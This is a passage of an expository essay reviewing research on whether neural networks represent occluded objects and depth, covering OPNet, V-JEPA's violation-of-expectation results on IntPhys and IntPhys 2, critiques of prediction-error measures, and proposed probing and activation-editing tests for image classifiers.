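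*Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019) compared small feedforward classifiers with recurrent ones that processed the same image for four steps. Each image showed a digit behind two to four others, drawn as if at different distances, and the network had to identify the one at the back. With four digits in front, the basic feedforward network was wrong 51.2% of the time and the best recurrent network 45.5%. Doubling the number of filters in the feedforward network didn't help, so the recurrent network's advantage was not simply due to size.

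The recurrent networks' advantage grew when all the networks received both a left-eye and a right-eye image. With three covering digits, the error was 26.7% for the basic feedforward network and 18.9% for the best recurrent one.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the output. They measured the distance from its activations for a covered digit to those for the same digit uncovered, and to those for the covering digits alone. Over the four steps, the first distance shrank relative to the second. With invented distances, the ratio of the first to the second might fall from 6/5 = 1.2 to 4/5 = 0.8.

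The network may be filling in the missing strokes, but the ratio could also fall for simpler reasons. It would fall from 6/5 to 6/8, for instance, if the activations only moved away from the covering digits. And in a layer just before the output, activations for covered and uncovered 4s should become more alike as the network classifies both as 4s with more confidence. The paper's title claims only that recurrence discounts the covering objects.

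A probe for the missing strokes couldn't have decided between these explanations, because every digit was in the same font, so knowing that a digit was a 4 was enough to know what its hidden part looked like. Handwritten 4s vary, so the label wouldn't determine their hidden strokes. If a probe could predict how a particular handwritten 4 continued behind its cover better than is possible from the label and the position of the visible strokes alone, that would be evidence of completion.

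The digit networks were trained on covered digits, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from photographs in which the main object is mostly visible. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* found that networks trained with and without covered objects differed most in their higher layers. The researchers infer that retraining only those layers may be enough for an ordinary network to recognise covered objects well.

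Recurrence of this kind doesn't provide object permanence. The digit networks reset their recurrent inputs to zero at the start of each image, so after four steps the activations still depend only on that image. They would produce the same activations for the final frame that the two films share, whichever film it came from. To track the ball, a network must carry information from one frame to the next.

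### What happens when a detector gets a memory?

*Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues, 2020) introduces OPNet, a system that adds such a memory to a network for single images. OPNet's input videos show five to ten simple solids on a surface, including a small golden ball that the system must locate in every frame. Cones can cover the ball and then slide away with it inside.

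OPNet starts with an object detector, which finds and names the objects in each frame separately. The researchers fine-tuned the detector on frames from their films. For each object, it passes on four numbers for the rectangle around the object and one for whether the object is visible. If the detector doesn't find the ball, all five of the ball's numbers are zero.

These numbers go to two LSTMs, recurrent networks that keep a stored state and update it with each frame. The first gives each object a weight, which determines which object to follow. While the ball is visible, most of the weight should be on the ball, and once a cone covers it, on the cone. The second estimates where the ball is from the weighted average of the rectangles and its own stored state. In training, the system learns only from the ball's true position and gets no label for which cone hides it.

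The table shows the average overlap between the estimated and true rectangles. Overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they occupy. For example, two equal rectangles have an overlap of 67% if one is shifted sideways from the other by a fifth of its width. "Covered" means under a motionless cone, and "carried" means under a moving one.

| System | Visible | Behind an object | Covered | Carried |
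|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a fixed rule | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Detector with one LSTM | 81.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 21.5 |
| Detector with a transformer and an LSTM | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| OPNet | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 |

OPNet did best overall, but the fixed rule did equally well when a cone carried the ball. The rule stores the ball's last visible position and then follows whatever object is nearest to that position. A system can therefore locate a carried object fairly well with a stored position and one sensible assumption. OPNet's main limitation here was often the detector. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with the true rectangles, OPNet's score for carried balls rose to 76.4%, while the fixed rule's rose only to 59.3%.

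Suppose two films end with the same pair of closed cones, but the ball is under the left cone in one and under the right cone in the other. The detector produces the same rectangles for both final frames, with zeros for the ball. If OPNet gives the ball's correct position in both films, it must be using information kept from earlier frames. The detector keeps nothing between frames, so OPNet's object permanence must come from outside the detector.

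The same would be true of a frozen classifier connected to an LSTM. If the combined system followed the ball, the classifier's features would account for identifying and locating the ball while it was visible, and later for locating the cone. The LSTM would store which cone hides the ball.

A network with a memory still has to learn how hidden objects move. Shamsian and colleagues also trained OPNet without giving it the ball's position in frames where the ball was hidden. Instead, they penalised it for changing its estimate from one frame to the next, which favoured predictions that a hidden ball stays put. This version still scored 69.0% for balls under motionless cones, but its score for balls carried by moving cones fell from 56.0% to 27.5%. Without examples of where carried balls were, it hadn't learned that a moving cone takes the ball along.

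## Do networks trained on video keep track of hidden objects?

OPNet's training supplied the hidden ball's position. Ordinary video doesn't label that position, but it does provide evidence that a still photograph lacks, such as a ball rolling behind a box and coming out again. If a network is trained to predict missing parts of the video, representing the ball while it is hidden should lower its error. These networks are a good comparison for image classifiers because they show what a network can learn about hidden objects from video alone.

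These networks take in only a few seconds at a time, so the argument about two films with the same final frame still applies to films with the same final few seconds. A network that receives only the last three seconds has no record of a ball that went behind a screen ten seconds ago.

### What a longer look shows

An infant who fails Piaget's search test may still represent the covered toy but be unable to plan the movements to uncover it. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published an experiment that required no reaching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box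 were not there.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Novelty alone would predict the opposite, since they had already grown tired of watching the full swing. Psychologists call this design a violation-of-expectation test, and many take the results as evidence of "core knowledge". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, describe core knowledge as a set of specialised systems for representing objects that work from early in life.

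Critics point out that the screen moves farther in the impossible event, so infants may look longer simply because they prefer to watch more movement. Showing the full swing beforehand reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Results also depend on the measure used. In a 2012 experiment on object permanence, Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson tracked infants' pupils from moment to moment and found changes that an average over the whole event would have hidden. A longer look shows that infants distinguish the two events, but it doesn't by itself show that they do so by representing the hidden box, and tests on networks have the same weakness.

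### How to measure a network's surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into features, and a predictor, which estimates the features of whatever the encoder didn't receive. Training hides large blocks of each clip from the encoder, and the predictor learns to match the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete clip. Nobody labels the videos or marks the objects in them.

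To test the trained network on a film, an experimenter goes through it in short windows:

1. The encoder turns the first frames of a window into features.
2. The predictor estimates the features of the remaining frames.
3. The copy of the encoder computes the actual features of those frames.
4. The experimenter measures how far apart the estimated and actual features are, moves the window along by two frames and repeats the process.

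If x stands for the earlier frames of a window and y for the later ones, the surprise is

S = ‖p(f(x)) − g(x, y)‖₁

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor and g gives the actual features of the later frames, computed from the whole window. The bars mean that one adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. "Surprise" is only a name for this error.

Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen, and the predictor estimates the features (0.9, 0.2) for the spot where it should come out. In the possible film, the ball appears and the actual features are (0.8, 0.3), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. In the impossible film, nothing comes out and the actual features are (0.1, 0.6), so the surprise is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. If each film has three other windows, each with a surprise of 0.4, the average surprise over the four windows is 0.35 for the possible film and 0.60 for the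 impossible one.

The network gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible film. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing would score 50%. The films in a pair have to match closely because the difference in surprise is small. On object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible films and 0.56 for possible ones, and it varied by more than that from scene to scene.

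### What V-JEPA achieved

Garrido and colleagues used two benchmarks of simulated scenes, IntPhys and GRASP, and one of filmed real objects, InfLevel-lab. The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. To see which properties accounted for such scores, they trained a somewhat smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
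|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity (objects don't jump between places) | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support (unsupported objects fall) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did better than the untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on one style of video. It did not do significantly better than them on tests of whether solid objects pass through each other, whether objects respond to collisions, or whether objects keep their colour.

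IntPhys has a private test set on which researchers can compare networks with people, who tend to miss violations that happen out of sight. On object permanence, the largest V-JEPA got 0.28% of pairs wrong and people got 12.5% wrong. A harder version requires judging each film by itself, and for this Garrido and colleagues used the highest surprise in a film instead of the average. V-JEPA then had a 19% chance of ranking a possible film as more surprising than an impossible one, compared with 24% for people. When the violation happened behind something, these figures rose to 28% and 30%.

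VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels instead of features, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues argue that predicting in a learned feature space is the key, though they don't claim that pixel prediction must fail. The two networks were also trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what they predict.

Accuracy depended heavily on the training videos. A V-JEPA trained only on short clips of simple actions with objects performed close to chance, while one trained on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials, did best. Even 128 hours of unique tutorial video, repeated many times, were enough for over 70% accuracy on every IntPhys property. The researchers conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge, which leaves open whether infants learn object permanence this way.

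The scores also depend on how many frames the network receives before it predicts. For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers chose the number that gave each method its highest accuracy on each property. On IntPhys, they used the lowest error across several numbers of frames. With a single setting for everything, V-JEPA's accuracy fell but remained above chance.

In that single setting, V-JEPA received two frames and predicted the next 14 all at once. At the frame rate used for IntPhys, the two frames cover about a quarter of a second and the prediction covers the next 1.9 seconds. A network could do well here by estimating where a visible ball will be a second later, which requires some representation of how objects move and persist, but little memory. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA may struggle if the ball is already hidden by the end of the frames it receives.

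### A harder benchmark

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) designed *IntPhys 2* to demand more of memory. In every test film, something goes out of view, either behind an object or because the camera moves away and back. The scenes are far more realistic than in IntPhys, and objects stay hidden for longer.

Both benchmarks use sets of four films so that a network can't do well from the end of each film alone. In one set, two films might start with a ball and two without. A screen then covers the spot, and one film in each pair ends with a ball and the other without. A film is possible if its start and end agree. A network that always predicted balls less accurately than empty floor would be right about one pair and wrong about the other, and so would score 50%. To do better, it has to relate what comes after the screen to what came before.

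The table gives accuracy on the main set of 1,012 films, and on the parts that test permanence with a fixed camera and with a moving one. Cosmos is an NVIDIA network that predicts future video, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a Google model that gave written answers to questions about the films.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
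| People | Not reported | 96.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 58.8 |

The gap is large even though the comparison favours the networks. People judged single films, which is harder than comparing two, and the researchers combined three people's answers by majority vote. For the networks, they reported the best of about a dozen settings in each column. Reporting the best setting matters most for the small groups of films. The fixed-camera permanence scores are consistent with a group of 52 pairs, and the best of a dozen independent sets of random guesses on 52 pairs would average about 61%. V-JEPA's 67.7% with a moving camera is harder to attribute to luck, but with this many networks and groups of films,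 an occasional high score is likely.

IntPhys 2 limits what one can conclude from the original result, but doesn't overturn it. V-JEPA distinguishes possible from impossible events in short, simple films, but mostly fails to in long, complicated ones. Bordes and colleagues attribute this partly to memory. Their films last about ten seconds, so fitting the relevant events into the network's input window requires dropping frames, which makes the motion jerkier. The scenery is also harder, so the results don't show whether the network failed to retain a hidden object or failed to follow it while it was visible.

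Cosmos scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, which also weakens the argument for feature prediction. Bordes and colleagues group Cosmos with the pixel-predicting networks because it predicts a compressed code designed for reconstructing the picture.

### What else can raise the error

A network's prediction error can be high because an event is impossible or simply because it is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated these two causes using a simulated ball that fell towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

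| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
| Ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, over both gaps and platforms. Over a gap, the higher error is consistent with the network detecting an impossible event. Over a platform, however, it means the network had a higher error for a ball landing normally than for one passing through solid material. When the researchers chose a cut-off on separate films and classified every film with a higher error as impossible, accuracy was 80.7% for gaps and 27.1% for platforms. The cut-off wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible films, including every normal landing.

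The error also changed for reasons unrelated to physics. Repeating a single frame, so that nothing moved, usually gave a higher error than the original film. Shifting the colours throughout a film lowered the error.

These results show that one can't take a single high error as a sign that the network registered a violation. They cast less doubt on V-JEPA's IntPhys score, because a fixed preference for one kind of ending would score near 50% on that test's sets of four films. The experiment also tested solidity, on which Garrido and colleagues had found no significant gain over untrained networks, and used V-JEPA 2 instead of the original.

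Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's features, using films from IntPhys 2. The probes were 57.9% accurate at telling possible from impossible films, where guessing would score 50%. A separate probe was 97.7% accurate at identifying whether a film had its original colours, shifted colours, a recoloured object or reduced brightness, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers warn that the two tasks have no common scale, so the scores don't show that the features contain far more information about appearance than about physics. Detecting that a whole film is darker is easy for almost any system, and simple pixel statistics scored 79.1% on the appearance task. They scored 50.0% on physics, so V-JEPA 2's 57.9% is a modest but real improvement.

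On films with unaltered appearance, the physics score was only 54.8%, and its advantage over pixel statistics was uncertain. Although these probes learned from labelled examples, they did only about as well as V-JEPA 2's prediction error did on IntPhys 2, so noise in the error measure is probably not the only reason for V-JEPA 2's low score there. But the probes used features pooled over larger stretches of the film, which could dilute a brief violation in one corner of the picture.

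### Is the surprise in the right place?

A network could also get a pair right because of differences unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, therefore marked the patches and frames where the possible and impossible films visibly differ. They calculated the difference in error twice, over the whole picture and over the marked patches only.

Their clearest example of disagreement comes from a small V-JEPA that they trained on BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. Early in training, the local and global measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Only the local measure was right on 24 of these pairs, and only the global one on the other 19.

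This casts little doubt on the larger V-JEPA, because the small network had not learned to detect violations. It was right on 66 of the 150 pairs by the global measure and 71 by the local one, both below the 75 expected from guessing. Agreement between the measures isn't evidence of understanding either, since it was about 89% both before and after training.

Comparing the networks is more informative. A small V-JEPA trained on another set of children's head-camera videos had its accuracy on continuity fall from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked patches, so most of its apparent success had come from elsewhere in the picture. The large V-JEPA's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73% on this stricter test. Both the large V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 also kept fairly high accuracy on whether objects stay unchanged.

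The local measure can also mislead. In one pair of films from IntPhys, three of the four networks had a higher error at the marked place for the possible film. Xu and Cai suspect this is because only the possible film had a moving object there. An empty background is easy to predict, even when a ball should be crossing it.

### Looking for the hidden ball itself

All of these tests use the error that follows as evidence that the network represents the hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for the object in V-JEPA 2's predictions while the object was still hidden. They simulated a ball moving across a textured background and withheld the strip of the picture along its path from the encoder, so the predictor had to fill in that strip's features. They compared the predicted features with the encoder's features for two complete videos, one in which the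 ball carried on and one in which it vanished, and counted how often the prediction was closer to those of the first video.

Immediately after the ball disappeared, the prediction from one of the larger versions of V-JEPA 2 was closer to the film with the ball in 92% of scenes. In the next step, 0.27 seconds later, it was closer in none of them. A faint trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to affect the comparison. The model did somewhat better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden, averaging 41% from half a second onwards. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97–98%.

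V-JEPA 2's encoder kept information about the hidden ball. After the researchers closed the ball in a box, a linear probe on the encoder's features could still identify what was inside, scoring 91–100% for the remaining 3.5 seconds. This is possible because the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so the features of the closed box can include information from when it was open. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed, so the predictor did not use the information the encoder had.

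This version scored 84% on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's tests, even though it loses a ball in a third of a second. What each test leaves visible may partly explain the difference. In their main experiment, everything around the hidden strip stayed visible, so the predictor could fill the strip with more background. In the IntPhys test, the entire later picture is missing, so the predictor has to rely on earlier frames. When the researchers hid a band throughout the clip and 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the same version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but two other versions still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

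Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor briefly on simulated balls in boxes. Before this training, its predictions for the reopened box almost never contained the ball, and afterwards they always did. Its IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on simulated scenes without boxes improved that score too. So for these networks, a higher IntPhys score was not a reliable sign that the network represented a hidden object.

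The experiment used much simpler scenes than the videos V-JEPA 2 learned from, and it didn't test the original V-JEPA. It is still the most direct test of permanence described here. It suggests that the original result shows sensitivity to violations in short films, and that a network can have this sensitivity without keeping a lasting record of where the hidden object is.

### Is watching enough?

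In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The network scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. The researchers conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. Infants learn about objects while handling them, and the researchers suspect that this matters, so they propose adding information about a child's own movements.

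Their experiment shows that training on head-camera video does not quickly solve the problem, but it is weak evidence about the limits of visual data. All the networks scored close to chance, so the benchmark could hardly show which data were better. The 472 hours of head-camera video amount to less than six weeks of waking life, at 12 hours a day. The network also saw only about 467,000 clips in training, by Xu and Cai's count, while the V-JEPA networks of Garrido and colleagues each saw about 276 million, nearly 600 times as many. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam captures only part of what children see. They did not train a network with movement data, so their proposal remains a hypothesis.

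Other results suggest that how a network learns from video may be as important. Xie and Alanwar continued V-JEPA 2's training on ordinary videos, some showing people and robots handling objects, and the networks then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Their networks learned about boxes from simulated video alone. Neither kind of training included a record of anyone's movements.

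Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach a video model object permanence by training it on 1.5 million simulated clips of hidden, blocked and colliding objects. They then had 14 video models generate what happens next in a scene, for example when two marked boxes swap places and reopen. In blind comparisons, people ranked the model trained on these clips first among the four that continue a given video, and third overall. These rankings measure which videos people preferred, not how often a model put the hidden object in the right place.

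### What follows for image classifiers

V-JEPA's success is not evidence that a classifier has object permanence, because a classifier doesn't receive a sequence of frames or learn to predict what is missing. Representing depth doesn't require keeping track of anything over time, so V-JEPA 2's failures are not evidence that a classifier can't do it.

The violation-of-expectation test doesn't work on an ordinary classifier, because the classifier makes no predictions about later frames. An experimenter could add a predictor and train it on the classifier's features from successive frames. Hristov and colleagues tested two systems of this kind, built on a frozen DINOv2. As with OPNet, any memory of a hidden ball would be in the added predictor.

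McDougall attributed the classifier's lack of a 3D model to its training on still images, and that training is enough to explain a lack of object permanence. It is less clear how learning from category labels would affect a network trained on video. Bordes and colleagues mention an earlier test that measured how unusual impossible films were for networks trained to name the action in a video. The test found no evidence that the networks understood the violations in the films. But it didn't measure prediction error, and the networks weren't trained to predict, so the result doesn't show that learning from labels prevents a network from representing hidden objects. A fairer comparison would train one video network to name actions and another to predict missing features, using the same clips, and then probe both for the position of a ball that had just gone out of sight.

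## What experiment would settle whether a classifier has a concept of 3D space?

No single experiment would settle the question, because each of the four claims about 3D space needs its own. But three tests on the same networks could distinguish between the main accounts of a classifier's depth signal. Researchers have already developed many parts of these tests, mostly for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. No published study appears to have run the first or third test on an image classifier, and the combined programme below is a proposal.

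The tests compare three hypotheses:

1. Picture cues only. The activations record features of the flat picture that tend to go with distance, such as height in the frame or fineness of texture. A probe can turn these into a depth estimate, but the network never combines them into one.
2. Surface map. The network combines the cues into a single map of the visible surfaces, like Marr's 2½-D sketch.
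3. Solid shape. The activations describe a shape alike from every viewpoint, and the network relies on that description to choose labels.

The third hypothesis joins viewpoint consistency to use, so it has to pass both the second and the third test.

| Test | Picture cues only | Surface map | Solid shape, used for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Rooms turned upside down | Near and far tend to swap | Depth order mostly survives | Depth order mostly survives |
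| 1b. One cue misleads | Estimates follow that cue | Other cues limit the error | Other cues limit the error |
| 1c. Ames room | A person and the floor underfoot get different depths | They get the same depth, right or wrong | They get the same depth, right or wrong |
| 2a. One readout for all views of unfamiliar solids | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2b. A separate readout for each viewing angle | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
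| 3. Shifting a car's encoded depth | Label moves no more than under control shifts | No prediction | Label moves between "car" and "toy" |

### Test 1: depth when the cues mislead

The experimenter trains a depth probe on ordinary photographs, with the usual controls, then tests it without retraining on pictures in which familiar depth cues are misleading. The training photographs should show many kinds of places. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) points out that the street scenes in the KITTI collection offer mainly two cues, position in the picture and apparent size, so a probe trained only on them could learn little else.

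The easiest version of the experiment is to turn photographs of rooms upside down. Each point keeps its measured depth, but the rule that lower points are nearer now gives the wrong order. This works only if the camera pointed somewhat downwards. If the camera was level and halfway between floor and ceiling, near surfaces appear at both the top and the bottom of the picture, so turning it over hardly changes how depth varies with height. Upside-down rooms are also unfamiliar, which could make any depth estimate worse. A reversed depth order would therefore be good evidence that the probe relies on height in the picture, but noisy estimates would be hard to interpret.

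Rendered scenes allow finer control. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, placed two simple solids in a virtual room and set their depth, apparent size and height in the picture independently. When both cues agreed with the true depth, the model Qwen3-VL-8B picked the nearer solid 94.4% of the time. When the nearer solid was higher in the picture and the two looked the same size, it was right only 42.8% of the time. Yet a linear probe on the difference between the two solids' activations gave the right depth order in 99.0% of those scenes.

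The 99.0% doesn't rule out the picture-cue hypothesis, even for this model. The scenes contained fog and a light at the camera, so nearer solids probably looked clearer and brighter, and the probe could have used that. A version of the experiment for classifiers should remove the fog and the light, or make the cues they create as unreliable as the others.

The scenes used to train the probe matter too. Zou and Marttinen trained theirs on renderings in which neither an object's size nor its height in the image predicted depth. Height does predict depth in ordinary photographs. Among their pairs of objects from indoor photographs with a clear difference in height, the lower object was nearer in 76.3%. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger pattern in a benchmark for vision-language models, where the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and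 lower in only 10.7%. A probe trained on photographs may therefore learn to rely on height even if the network also contains a better depth signal. To check for this, the experimenter needs to train a second probe on renderings in which these cues are unrelated to depth. If the first probe fails on scenes where the cues are misleading and the second succeeds, the first failed because of what it learned from the photographs.

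Forced perspective can also provide misleading scenes, because an unusual camera position makes something look larger, smaller, nearer or farther than it is, as when a tourist seems to hold up a monument. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes a way to generate such pictures automatically. Each picture must keep some valid cue, because a perfect illusion has the same pixels as the scene it imitates. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, tests six cues separately: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. The proposed experiment would make each of these cues misleading in turn while keeping the others valid.

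*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) offers a simple way to score such scenes. Dan balanced questions about rendered scenes so that following a particular cue would give the right answer exactly half the time, then subtracted accuracy on the questions where the cue misleads from accuracy on those where it helps. On one set, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. Its answers therefore agreed with the cue (96 + 39)/2 = 67.5% of the time. Dan warns that a gap alone doesn't prove reliance on the cue, because the misleading scenes may be harder for other reasons. Running the same scenes through a network trained to estimate depth would show how much harder they are.

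Even a small gap would be only modest evidence for a surface map, since a weighted average of six cues would also resist one misleading cue. The Ames room, a distorted room that Adelbert Ames invented in 1934, is more useful here. *Stereoscopic Cinema* (2015) explains that the room looks normal through a single peephole, while people standing in its far corners look tiny or huge.

Suppose two people, each 1.7 m tall, stand 3 m and 6 m away in corners that appear equally distant. A system that estimated distance from people's usual height would be right about both, because the farther person looks half as tall. A system that relied on the apparent shape of the room would wrongly place them at the same distance, roughly as human viewers do. Scoring the probe against true depth would therefore favor a network that did not use the room's shape.

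A better test compares the depth estimates for a person's feet and for the floor beside them. If the classifier has a surface map, the two estimates should match, even if both are wrong. If the estimates depend on separate cues, the classifier might place the person at 6 m and the floor underfoot at 4 m. The experimenter should also render figures hanging in mid-air in front of the floor, for which the estimates should differ. Without this control, agreement might only mean that neighbouring patches have similar activations.

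A network can misjudge an illusion and still have a depth map. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents almost 3,000 scenes with illusions, such as flat artwork that looks solid, that misled leading depth estimators, including some that receive two or more views. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) provides 26 real scenes with measured depths, including flat patterns that look like holes in a wall, and these easily mislead networks that estimate depth from one picture. All of these networks produce depth maps, so a classifier's failure on such an illusion wouldn't show that it lacks one.

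### Test 2: one readout for every view

The second test is whether one readout can recover the same shape from widely separated views of an unfamiliar object. The paperclip and mental-rotation experiments came close, but they measured whether a network recognised an object or could tell it from its mirror image. This test would measure part of the shape itself.

Imagine computer-generated solids that resemble nothing in particular, except that each has a nose and a knob. The nose gives the solid a front, and therefore a left and right of its own. Let X be the knob's distance to one side of the line from nose to tail, and Z its distance along that line, both measured from the solid's centre. If the solid turns through an angle θ about a vertical axis, the paperclip formula gives the knob's sideways position x in the picture, and a similar one gives its relative depth z:

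x = X cos θ + Z sin θ

z = Z cos θ − X sin θ

The readout has to estimate X, which stays the same however the solid turns. From a surface map, the answer is

X = x cos θ − z sin θ

Suppose a readout has to report X, a knob's sideways position relative to the solid's own front, and the knob is at X = 4 cm and Z = 3 cm. In the front view, its position relative to the viewer is x = 4 and z = 3, so the answer is x. After a quarter turn, x = 3 and z = −4, so the answer is −z. If the activations encode only x and z, recovering X for every knob position takes a different weighted sum at each angle. If they already describe the solid relative to its own front, one weighted sum works from every angle.

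The experimenter trains the readouts on one group of solids and tests them on another. A control receives only the positions of the nose and the knob in the picture, plus the viewing angle. If the network has no depth information for unfamiliar solids, readouts from its activations should do no better than this control. The solids should have no texture and no usual pose. Siddiqui and colleagues used untextured chairs and gave each one a random starting orientation.

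An organised set of views, like the one in Koenderink and van Doorn's theory, might also need a different readout for each angle. So if a classifier failed 2a, that would be evidence against a solid model, but not against every form of viewpoint consistency.

### Test 3: can a change in depth turn a car into a toy?

People judge an object to be the same size even as its image shrinks with distance, which psychologists call size constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a distant car that looks as large as a nearby one. If a classifier similarly uses depth to estimate an object's size, and uses that size to choose a label, then changing the depth it encodes should change the label.

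A car 4.5 m long at a distance of 45 m spans about 4.5/45 = 0.1 radian. A toy 9 cm long at 0.9 m spans 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 radian as well. For an object of angular width a, the length is approximately

S = aZ

If the network encodes a depth of 45 m, the object should be 4.5 m long. If it encodes 0.9 m, one fiftieth of that depth, the object should be 9 cm long.

Suppose a linear probe reads the logarithm of depth, w·h + b = ln Z. Going from 45 m to 0.9 m changes this by −ln 50, or −3.91. With ŵ as the direction of w, the experimenter edits the activations of the car's patches to

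h' = h − (3.91/|w|)ŵ

and runs the remaining layers. With invented scores, the network might give the unedited picture 3.0 for "car" and 1.0 for "toy", and the edited one 1.5 and 2.5. Between these two labels, the probability of "toy" would rise from 12% to 73%. The opposite edit to a picture of the toy should move its label towards "car".

For comparison, the experimenter makes equally long shifts in random directions, which would typically change the probe's depth estimate by only about 15%. Random directions are a weak control by themselves, so the experiment also needs directions along which the activations vary as much as they do with depth, such as one for brightness. A shift large enough to change the depth estimate by a factor of 50 might also produce activations that no real picture would, so the experimenter should shift in small steps and stay within the range that real pictures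 produce.

A further check distinguishes depth from a general "toy" signal. Suppose the network treats anything shorter than about 0.64 m as a toy (halfway between 9 cm and 4.5 m on a logarithmic scale). The label of a car that spans 0.1 radian should then change at an encoded depth of 6.4 m. For a car that spans 0.2 radian, it should change at 3.2 m, and for one that spans 0.05 radian, at about 13 m. If the edited direction only encodes how toy-like something looks, there is no reason to expect the label to change at these depths.

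Zou and Marttinen showed that this kind of edit can work in vision-language models. They found which solid the activations marked as nearer, then pushed the two solids' activations further apart along the depth direction. When height was a misleading cue for Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit raised its accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4%. Edits along random directions left accuracy at 41.5%, and reversing the edit lowered it. But in Gemma-4-12B, the same method raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, even though a probe could read depth order from its activations almost perfectly. Both models were also answering a question about distance, whereas a classifier has to name the object.

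Other evidence suggests that classifiers may ignore size. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, had people search rendered scenes for objects such as a toothbrush. People missed the target more often when it was three to four times too large for its surroundings, even when they had looked straight at it. Three object detectors did not miss these oversized targets more often. One gave a computer keyboard near a hand a 50% probability of being a mobile phone, though the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. Newer models may not rely on apparent size either. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), enlarging the picture of an isolated object by 1.4 times left the median prediction unchanged in all 12 vision-language models tested.

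Before editing any activations, the experimenter should check whether the classifier can use distance to tell a real car from a toy one. ImageNet's usual thousand categories include several kinds of car but no toy car, so the network needs training with both labels.

### Background, blur and surface detail

In photographs, toy cars differ from real cars in more than size. They stand on tables, often in front of a blurred background, and have simpler wheels and shinier surfaces. Background alone can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that VGG-16's accuracy at naming objects fell by 27 percentage points when the objects appeared in unlikely settings, such as a hatchet in a supermarket. People's accuracy fell by 13 or 14 points.

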